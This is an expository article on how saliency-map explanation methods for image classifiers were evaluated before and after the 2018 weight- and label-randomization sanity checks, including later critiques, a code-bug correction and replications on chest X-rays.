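# How the saliency sanity checks changed the evaluation of explainable AI

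## Saliency maps and how they were judged before 2018

A saliency map is an image that marks how much each pixel of an input picture supposedly mattered to a model's output. Researchers mostly draw such maps for neural-network image classifiers, programs that turn pixels into a score for each class ("gazelle", "fireboat") using millions of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading its weights, so people look at a saliency map instead. If a network labels a photograph "gazelle" and the map's bright pixels are on the animal, a person may conclude that the network used the animal. If they are on the grass, a developer has a fault to look into. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that doctors could also benefit from seeing which part of a medical image led to a recommendation, because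 they could then allow for the model's weaknesses.

Saliency methods belong to a wider family called attribution methods, which assign importance scores to input features of any kind, including words and table columns. Both are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand how AI models work. By 2017 the field had many saliency methods but no agreed way of choosing among them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed checking whether a method's maps change when the experimenter randomizes the network's weights or its training labels. Until then, researchers had mostly judged saliency methods by other criteria.

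### The methods

Write $x$ for the image and $S(x)$ for the score that the network gives to one chosen class. The simplest saliency method is the gradient map:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A gradient saliency map measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by starting from a linear model, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it is approximately linear near a given image, and the weights of that linear approximation are the gradient. They took the absolute value of the gradient and kept the largest of the red, green and blue values for each pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, using the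 same backpropagation as training.

Gradient maps are noisy, and they can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues gave a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, the standard activation function in these networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which is usually called saturation. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output.

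Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, to estimate what the pixel contributed to the score:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In a linear model, the product is exactly the amount that each pixel adds to the output. Multiplying by the input doesn't help with the flat function above, since 2 times 0 is still 0. It also has a side effect, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad*. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network relies on the ball.

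Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

On the toy function, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output. In general, the pixel scores add up to the change in the output, $S(x) - S(x')$, a property known as completeness.

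SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $g_i$ added:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x + g_i)$$

Here $E$ can be any of the other methods. Smilkov and colleagues preferred a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Let $a$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward and $R$ the signal that reaches it on the way back. The signal that travels on towards the image is

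$$R_{\text{next}} = \mathbf{1}[a > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

where each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. In words: the method follows the gradient back to the pixels but sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so that only signals in favour of the output survive. Ordinary backpropagation applies just the first condition. The second comes from an older technique, the "deconvnet". Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two almost as a by-product of a paper about whether networks need pooling layers, and they noted that the result is no true gradient.

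Grad-CAM works higher up. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GC}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

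where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The result is a blurry patch, 14 by 14 cells in the VGG network that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used. To get detail back they enlarged the patch to the size of the image and multiplied it by the Guided Backpropagation map. The product is Guided Grad-CAM:

$$E_{\text{GGC}} = E_{\text{GC}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

The patch decides where the picture is bright, and Guided Backpropagation supplies the fine lines.

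### No answer key

These methods often produce different maps for the same image and network, and nobody knows what the correct map is. If a network labels a husky a wolf and the map highlights the snow behind the dog, the network may have relied on the snow, in which case the map has revealed a flaw in the model. But the network may instead have relied on the dog's face, in which case the map is wrong. The map alone is not enough to tell which happened. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method or from artefacts caused by altering the image. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) describes this uncertainty about the source of an error as a central obstacle to designing attribution methods.

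The same problem applies to visual noise. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered bright dots in a gradient map might accurately reflect how the network makes its decision. They suspected otherwise because the gradient for a single pixel fluctuates with changes to the image too small to see, which makes its value at any one point rather arbitrary. This is a decent argument for averaging, but they offered it as a conjecture.

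Sundararajan and colleagues abandoned empirical tests and proposed axioms instead. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Guided Backpropagation violates sensitivity, while Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms. They argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its class to meet a longer list of axioms, though *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Sundararajan and colleagues also called completeness a "sanity check", a year before the phrase took on its present meaning in this field. Axioms only narrow the choice, however, because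 one output must be divided among as many unknowns as there are pixels, and infinitely many maps have the correct total, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. A saliency map that highlights the snow is implausible, but it is faithful if the network did use the snow. In their survey *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected warnings from many researchers against treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness, or vice versa. They also found that a third of method papers still relied on examples alone.

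### What counted as a good map

Before 2018, researchers mostly judged saliency maps by eye. Springenberg and colleagues recommended Guided Backpropagation because its maps were sharper and cleaner than those of other methods. Smilkov and colleagues stated that there was no ground truth, so they inspected a random sample of 200 images for "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not the background. They judged SmoothGrad more coherent than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They found that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on plain backgrounds. They also noted that a map's appearance depends heavily on how it is presented, since it may come out almost entirely black unless the few extreme values are capped at around the 99th percentile.

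A stricter version of the same idea compared the map with the object's location as marked by a human annotator. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to correspond to that location. They used each map to outline the object, drew a box around the outline, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, where their method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent with five guesses allowed. The winning method, which was trained on annotated boxes, had an error rate of 29.9 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar test on a later ImageNet set. With one guess allowed, the error rate was 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 61.1 per cent for the gradient. They also used the "pointing game", which checks only whether the brightest point of the map falls on the object.

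These are the right tests if the aim is to find objects without training on bounding boxes, and the results are impressive given that limit. Using them to judge explanations assumes that the network relies on the same region the annotator marked. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that context can matter too, and their own map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf beneath it.

Selvaraju and colleagues went further than most by testing their maps with people. They reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained viewers tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when the two made identical predictions. Viewers would have struggled to do that if the two networks' maps had looked alike, so the study is relevant to whether the maps carry information about the model, although it measured which network people trusted.

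The third approach consulted the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had covered parts of an image to see which of them the classifier needed, and "pixel flipping", as *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) recounts, applied the idea to checking maps of handwritten digits. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned it into a general test for colour photographs. It goes like this. Rank the regions of the image by their score on the map. Replace the top-ranked region, a square of 9 by 9 pixels, with random values, and record the class score $f$. Do the same to the next region, and so on for 100 steps, by which time about 16 per cent of the image is gone. Then average the loss over all $L$ steps and all images:

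$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A large value means the score fell fast, so the map had highlighted pixels that the score depended on.

They ran this on 5,040 images from each of three collections, with a random ordering of regions as the baseline. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers while keeping its total constant, did best on all three, and the deconvnet came second. The gradient map did worse than the random ordering on one collection, whose scenes were unlike those the network was trained on. All five researchers had helped invent Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, and they argued that the test did not favour it.

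Of the three approaches, this one has the best claim to measure faithfulness, because the result depends on the network's own response. Its weakness is that a picture with squares of random colour in it is unlike the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues noted that the score may fall for that reason alone.

### Why an outline of the object always looks right

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes of brightness, without any training or model. Given a photograph of a bird against the sky, it outlines the bird. Adebayo and colleagues compared such outlines with the output of several saliency methods and found them strikingly similar. They warned of confirmation bias, in which a viewer who knows that the network classified the image as a bird sees the bird's outline and takes it for the reason.

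The drawing would do rather well by the standards of the time, because it is sharp and its highlights are on the object. A box around its largest connected piece would often land near the annotator's box. It might even beat a random ordering in the deletion test, because scrambling the outline of a bird removes something that a well-trained classifier probably uses. The drawing would do well without any information from the network because most test photographs contain one prominent object and most of the networks under study were accurate, so a picture of the object tends to match a picture of what the network used.

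When the network is wrong, which is when people most need an explanation, a map can highlight the right object without showing what the network relied on. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the husky, supposing that the network relied on the snow. A method that partly reconstructs its input, as they say Guided Backpropagation and the deconvnet do, can still highlight the dog. The map then passes the localization test, and the developer wrongly concludes that the network confuses two similar animals. Multiplying the gradients by the input can lead to a milder form of the same mistake, because, as Smilkov and colleagues observed, a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the final map even if the gradients contain none.

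Two teams found a problem with Guided Backpropagation before 2018. Selvaraju and colleagues, working with a photograph of a cat and a dog, found that it gave nearly identical maps for the two classes. Smilkov and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison, found Guided Backpropagation the weakest of the methods they tried, and left the reason as an open question. Unlike the other checks, this one keeps the image fixed and changes what the map is supposed to explain, so it can expose a method that only detects edges. But both teams changed only the class. Selvaraju and colleagues treated the result as a shortcoming and fixed it by multiplying the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

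Samek and colleagues came closer to changing the network. They insisted that a heatmap shows what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition, and they tracked their deletion score as a network trained, as a possible measure of the network's quality. They also assumed, in a passing remark, that "a random classifier will provide random heatmaps," which nobody had checked for several of the methods then in use.

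## The 2018 experiments with random weights and shuffled labels

An easy way to check Samek and colleagues' assumption about random classifiers is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, so that it can no longer classify anything, and draw the saliency map again. Adebayo and colleagues did this with a range of popular methods and presented the results in December 2018 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They took the idea for both their weight test and their label test from randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real result with the result of the same analysis on scrambled data.

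Both tests rest on the argument that an explanation method can't help with a task that depends on something the method ignores. Every explanation method has some invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't change its maps. An edge detector is an extreme case, since its output doesn't depend on the network at all. A developer debugging a network wants to know what is wrong with its learned weights, and a map that would look the same with any other weights contains no information about that.

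Adebayo and colleagues called the tests sanity checks because failing one disqualifies a method for a task, but passing doesn't show that the method is right. For example, a method that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass the random-weights test, since its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, but the maps would be worthless.

### Randomizing the weights

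Adebayo and colleagues ran their main tests on a widely distributed copy of Inception v3, a deep network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Its five top-ranked labels included the correct one 93.9 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

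In cascading randomization, the researchers replaced the weights of the last layer with random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and recomputed the saliency map. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until every layer was random. For Inception v3, this took 17 steps, each randomizing one block of the network. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the rest, to find out which layers each method depended on. The results were the same when they drew the random weights from a uniform distribution.

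They compared each new map with the original using four measures. Two of them were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ pixels without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s rank in one map and its rank in the other. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values, which treat evidence for a class and evidence against it alike. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth summarizes the direction of the edges in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels, as a "histogram of oriented gradients" (HOG), and correlates the two summaries. They used SSIM and HOG only on the ImageNet photographs, because the digits and clothes have a rather artificial structure. To calibrate the measures, they compared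 the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four averages came out within 0.002 of zero.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues reported that these methods' maps did not change on any of the networks, however many layers were randomized. Randomizing any single layer also left the maps almost unchanged. In one example, the researchers took a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and drew a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray before and after randomizing every weight. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, although the randomized network had lost everything it learned in training. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed as the network's weights were randomized.

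The evidence that Guided Grad-CAM fails the test is weaker than the evidence against Guided Backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so its output should darken in some places and brighten in others when the region highlighted by Grad-CAM moves. But an anonymous conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted draft looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. They were even bright in a corner where the Grad-CAM map was zero. The reviewer thought the maps were wrong, but the published paper still concluded that Guided Grad-CAM fails. Whether Grad-CAM itself passes also depends on the similarity measure, because by SSIM its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

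### Scrambled signs, same picture

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The maps also remained similar to the originals as measured by SSIM, HOG and rank correlation with absolute values. But the rank correlation with signs dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

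A made-up linear model with four pixels, where the gradient is just the weights, shows how both can be true.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Trained weights | 1.2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Random weights | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Input × trained weights | 0.12 | −0.2 | 1.5 | −6 |
| Input × random weights | −0.05 | 0.3 | −3 | −8 |

Without their signs, both products rank the pixels in the same order, from pixel 1 up to pixel 4, so the rank correlation is 1.0. With signs, the ranks are 3, 2, 4, 1 for the trained weights and 3, 4, 2, 1 for the random ones. The squared differences add up to 8, and the correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. For the absolute gradient alone, the ranks are 3, 2, 1, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 6, and the correlation is 0.4. (With four pixels, unrelated rankings often agree this well by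 accident. Over the tens of thousands of pixels in a photograph, such accidents average out.)

Pixels 3 and 4 are bright under either set of weights because their input values are at least 15 times larger than those of the other two, while no weight is more than four times larger than another in the same set. The input therefore determines which pixels are bright, and the weights mainly affect the signs, which an absolute-value map doesn't show.

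Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by two unrelated random vectors in place of gradients, compared the products, and found that the photograph dominated. They concluded that methods close to gradient times input might mostly return the input when the gradient is noisy, as it usually is. One reviewer thought that this applied mainly to MNIST, whose images have large areas of black. The reviewer objected more fundamentally to the special role of the value zero, which was also the problem behind Smilkov and colleagues' black ball. That role makes some sense for digits, where zero means "no ink", but not for photographs.

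The distinction between signed and absolute values came out of an argument earlier that year. Four of the six researchers had made a broader claim in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation, and that this was also true of Integrated Gradients. They had computed the correlation on absolute values and averaged it over 200 test images from each collection.

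Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in June with *A Note about*. They repeated the weight test on 50 MNIST digits and traced the high correlation to the analysis's use of absolute values and to the images' black background. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives a black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Each shared zero counts as agreement, and they showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zeros in the same places.

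When they kept the absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps of the trained and randomized networks dropped to about 0.4 and stayed there. They got nearly the same correlation, 0.424, by multiplying a digit by two unrelated random vectors. So the remaining correlation came from the shared input, as in the four-pixel example. The later paper's calibration against pure noise can't detect this effect, because a noise image shares no input with the map.

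This reply influenced the tests. A note on the workshop paper states that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaces it and addresses the concerns of Sundararajan and Taly, and the later paper reports both kinds of correlation. The two sides ended up closer than their titles suggest. Sundararajan and Taly said explicitly that they hadn't shown attribution methods to be trustworthy. They also agreed that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, so careless drawing can lose information, but they blamed the drawing rather than the method. An absolute-value map looks much the same for a trained network and a random one, so it makes little difference to the viewer which is at fault. But a developer who works with the signed scores has a better tool than the picture suggests.

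### Shuffling the labels

Unlike a network with random weights, the network in the label randomization test has learned something, but not how pictures relate to their classes. The idea came from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks reached zero training error, and training took only slightly longer than with true labels. On new images they did no better than chance, because they could only memorize which label went with which picture. Zhang and colleagues were studying why networks generalize, not how to explain them. Moritz Hardt worked on both papers, and Adebayo and colleagues named the earlier one as the inspiration for their test.

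Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained small networks until they got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. They then compared saliency maps of the same test images from these networks and from networks trained on the true labels. To explain the purpose, they gave the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation of a scan is the same for this network as for one trained on the correct diagnoses, it can't show how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

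The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM's patches also changed and became more disconnected. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) treat a low correlation between the two maps as necessary for a good method. By that standard, they rank Grad-CAM first, with an average rank correlation of almost 0.

The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still had positive scores across most of the digit, so a viewer who saw only the second map would probably have found it plausible. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clear. Mucsányi and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, because multiplying anything by an image of a 0 produces something that looks like a 0.

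One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper wasn't fully convinced by this test. A network has to memorize images to learn shuffled labels, and the features that help it memorize an image may also help it classify the image. A digit's strokes are an obvious example, because the black background offers nothing to memorize. A faithful map might therefore highlight the strokes under both sets of labels. Even so, the reviewer expected some difference between the maps. After the researchers added more methods and some ImageNet results, the reviewer raised the paper's score to 8 but still wanted a thorough discussion of this objection. The objection makes a failure here harder to interpret than a failure in the weight test, where the network has no learned features to highlight. The label test also used only small grey images that show little apart from the object.

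### Where the outlines come from

It may seem strange that Guided Backpropagation can draw a clean picture of a bird from a network full of random numbers. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had worked out why a few months before the NeurIPS conference. They considered a network with one layer of random filters, small grids of weights that slide over the image. For a single patch $y$ of the image, the map is, apart from its scale,

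$$\sum_i h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

Here $w_i$ is a filter, $V_i$ is the weight that connects its response on this patch to the class score, and the last factor keeps only the filters that responded to the patch. A random filter that responds to a patch resembles it a little, on average. If you add up many such filters with positive weights, their resemblance to the patch accumulates and their random differences cancel.

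Guided Backpropagation does this because it sets the negative $V_i$ to zero, so that $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters its map is approximately the input image itself, whichever class it is supposed to explain. They estimated that around a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels would bring the error below 0.1. The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, $h(V) = V$. About half of the filters then count against the patch, so the resemblances cancel as well and the result is noise. Setting the negative weights to zero therefore makes Guided Backpropagation's maps both clean and insensitive to the network. Nie and colleagues extended the argument to deeper random networks and concluded that the method also partly recovers the image in trained networks.

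Even earlier, in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi asked whether methods like the deconvnet are useful for visualizing single neurons, and gave a "partially negative" answer. Adebayo and colleagues cited them for showing that some of these methods barely distinguish one neuron from another, and acknowledged that their own findings on Guided Backpropagation were similar to those of Nie and colleagues. Their contribution was a procedure that anyone could run on any explanation method without first deriving a theorem about it.

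They offered some theory of their own for a network with a single filter of 3 by 3 pixels, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $l$ is the output and each $a$ is 1 if the filter's response at that position passed the ReLU and 0 if it didn't. In a patch of plain sky, all nine $a$'s are the same, so the gradient has the same value from one pixel to the next. Where the sky meets a roof, the pattern of ones and zeros changes and the gradient changes with it. Edges therefore appear in the map even though the filter is random. The reviewers weren't satisfied with this part. One called it "rather hand wavy", and another remarked that a single convolutional layer really is a kind of edge detector, in which case a map full of edges would be a correct explanation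 of it.

The comparison with an edge detector raised similar doubts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods whose maps looked most like edge drawings, Guided Backpropagation and its variants, were also the least sensitive to the randomization tests. When they set everything in a photograph except the edges to zero, these methods produced much the same maps as before. But one reviewer pointed out that neural networks do process edges and shapes, so the resemblance alone isn't surprising. The weight test is better evidence, because it shows that Guided Backpropagation produces the outline even for a network that can't recognize anything.

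However, the order and type of a network's layers affect how an image passes through it even before training. In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues cited an experiment in which a simple classifier, given the outputs of an untrained convolutional network, misclassified only 2 per cent of the MNIST test digits. They conjectured that low-level features from the first few layers dominate explanations, and that these features may be similar in trained and untrained networks. A map that ignores the weights can still reflect the architecture, and they accepted that it might be useful for a task where knowing the architecture is enough.

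### What the researchers claimed

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods that failed are inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or the data, such as debugging a model, finding outliers or explaining the relationship a model has learned. This follows from the invariance argument if the test measured invariance properly. Their abstract is less careful in stating that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process", since even the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly when the labels were shuffled. One reviewer had advised them to tone down such claims and write "model parameters" instead of "properties of the model", since a map may depend on the architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also tested each method on only a few networks, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that the outcome of the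 weight test depends on the task.

The reviewer who had questioned the Guided Grad-CAM maps liked the principle of the tests but warned that they can only identify bad explanations, so optimizing for them wouldn't take the field much further. Another regretted that the draft didn't say which methods people should use in future. The published version lists in one sentence which methods pass and which fail, which may or may not be a response to this request. Adebayo and colleagues described the paper as "a stepping stone" towards more rigorous evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and suggested that others look for further changes to the model or the data that an explanation ought to reflect.

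## What happened to Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients

Adebayo and colleagues said they were not giving a verdict on existing methods, but readers treated their list of passes and failures as a verdict. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, repeats the list. Mucsányi and colleagues call Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM essentially edge detectors.

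The 2018 paper influenced some researchers' choice of saliency methods. In *Deep Learning-Based Long Term Mortality Prediction in the National Lung Screening Trial*, a study of chest CT scans, the researchers considered four methods and used the gradient and Grad-CAM. They rejected Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, citing the 2018 paper for the claim that these methods' maps tend not to depend on the data or the model's weights. But *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, still credits Guided Backpropagation with "higher interpretability quality" because its maps are sharper, which is much the same reason Springenberg and colleagues gave for recommending it in 2014.

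### A bug in the Guided Backpropagation maps

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the weight randomization test behind the warning and got different Guided Backpropagation maps from those in the 2018 paper. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. In November 2020, Adebayo and colleagues posted a corrected version of their paper, with a note that they had redone the Guided Backpropagation experiments and that their conclusions remained the same.

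The corrected result is weaker but still counts against Guided Backpropagation. Its maps do change once the randomization reaches the early layers, so they depend at least partly on the weights. But when Sixt and colleagues randomized only the last layer of a VGG-16 network, the map stayed the same. The last layer turns the features the network has detected into class scores, so a method whose maps don't depend on that layer can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

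Sixt and colleagues also found that the problem was more common than the 2018 paper had suggested. Guided Backpropagation is one of many methods that send a custom score back through the network in place of the true gradient. Of the others they tested, only DeepLIFT passed. Those that failed included the commonly used variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the method that had come first in Samek and colleagues' deletion test.

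Sixt and colleagues' explanation applies to methods that pass back only positive scores. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every signal into a multiple of the same pattern. For example, suppose each layer replaces two numbers with two weighted averages, the first giving two thirds of the weight to the first number and the second giving two thirds to the second. The signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67) after one layer, and (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) after three. When the signal reaches the pixels, the choice of class hardly affects the picture. Sixt and colleagues treated Guided Backpropagation separately, because setting negative signals to zero on the way back isn't multiplication by a fixed matrix. For that method, they relied on Nie and colleagues'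 proof that it partly recovers the image.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a more favorable account of the whole family of methods. It argues that their maps show which information in the input the network used, rather than how much each pixel contributed to the score. It also cites work in which such methods helped detect spurious correlations. If this account is right, the maps are useful, but it is a mistake to read them as importance scores.

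### Pictures with two objects

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld objected to the choice of images in the weight test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a network with random weights may still respond to the digit, and a faithful map of the trained network should highlight the digit too. The two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method were perfect. Yona and Greenfeld suspected a similar problem with ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object.

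They described the problem in terms of causal inference. The experimenter wants to know how the choice of network affects the map, but the task influences both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses. They therefore proposed comparing networks across several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E_t(x) - E_{\text{rand}}(x)\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $E_t(x)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $E_{\text{rand}}(x)$ is the map for a random network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ comes from task $t$. If only the ordinary task is possible, this reduces to the original test. Yona and Greenfeld also considered other tasks, because a method that responds to the network on even one task can't be independent of it.

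So they built tasks where they knew what a correct map should show. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST picture. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both were right 99 per cent of the time. In another, they paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon. One picture in each pair showed an acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream or gondola, and the other showed an object from a second group. The correct label always came from the first group, so the network had to learn to ignore the baboon. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on these pairs until it reached about 77 per cent accuracy.

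Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. Their maps highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on the pairs, but highlighted both halves of the picture for a random network. With the digits, they highlighted whichever object the network had learned to name. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the sanity check gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

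They supported this with example maps rather than average similarity scores over a test set, which is a weakness in a debate that began with the unreliability of judging maps by eye. They also have to explain why the gradient passed the original test on the same single-object images that Guided Backpropagation failed on, since both methods should have failed if the images were the whole problem. One possible answer is that the gradient map of a random network is mostly noise, which differs from almost any other map, so the test was easy for the gradient to pass on those images.

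The espresso maps refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They are less useful to a developer who has only ordinary photographs of single objects. If a random network would have produced nearly the same map, the map is no evidence of what the trained network learned, whether the cause is the method or the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld accepted the test's principle that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it, but they objected that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

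### X-rays and brain data

Tests on medical images produced another reversal. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Julius Adebayo, tested eight saliency methods on networks they had trained to recognize pneumonia or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. They used cascading randomization on Inception v3, as in 2018, but added an explicit pass mark. A method passed if its maps before and after full randomization were less similar, as measured by SSIM, than its maps of two different X-rays typically were.

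| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, digits, clothes and photographs | Yona and Greenfeld, constructed tasks | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Not tested | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

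The passing threshold may explain some of this. Chest X-rays all have roughly the same layout, so outlines of two different chests probably look alike, which makes the threshold easy to meet for a method that draws outlines. It is harder to meet for the gradient, because gradient maps are noisy and two of them seldom look alike. Even so, anyone who cites "the sanity checks" for or against a method should say which images, network and threshold they mean.

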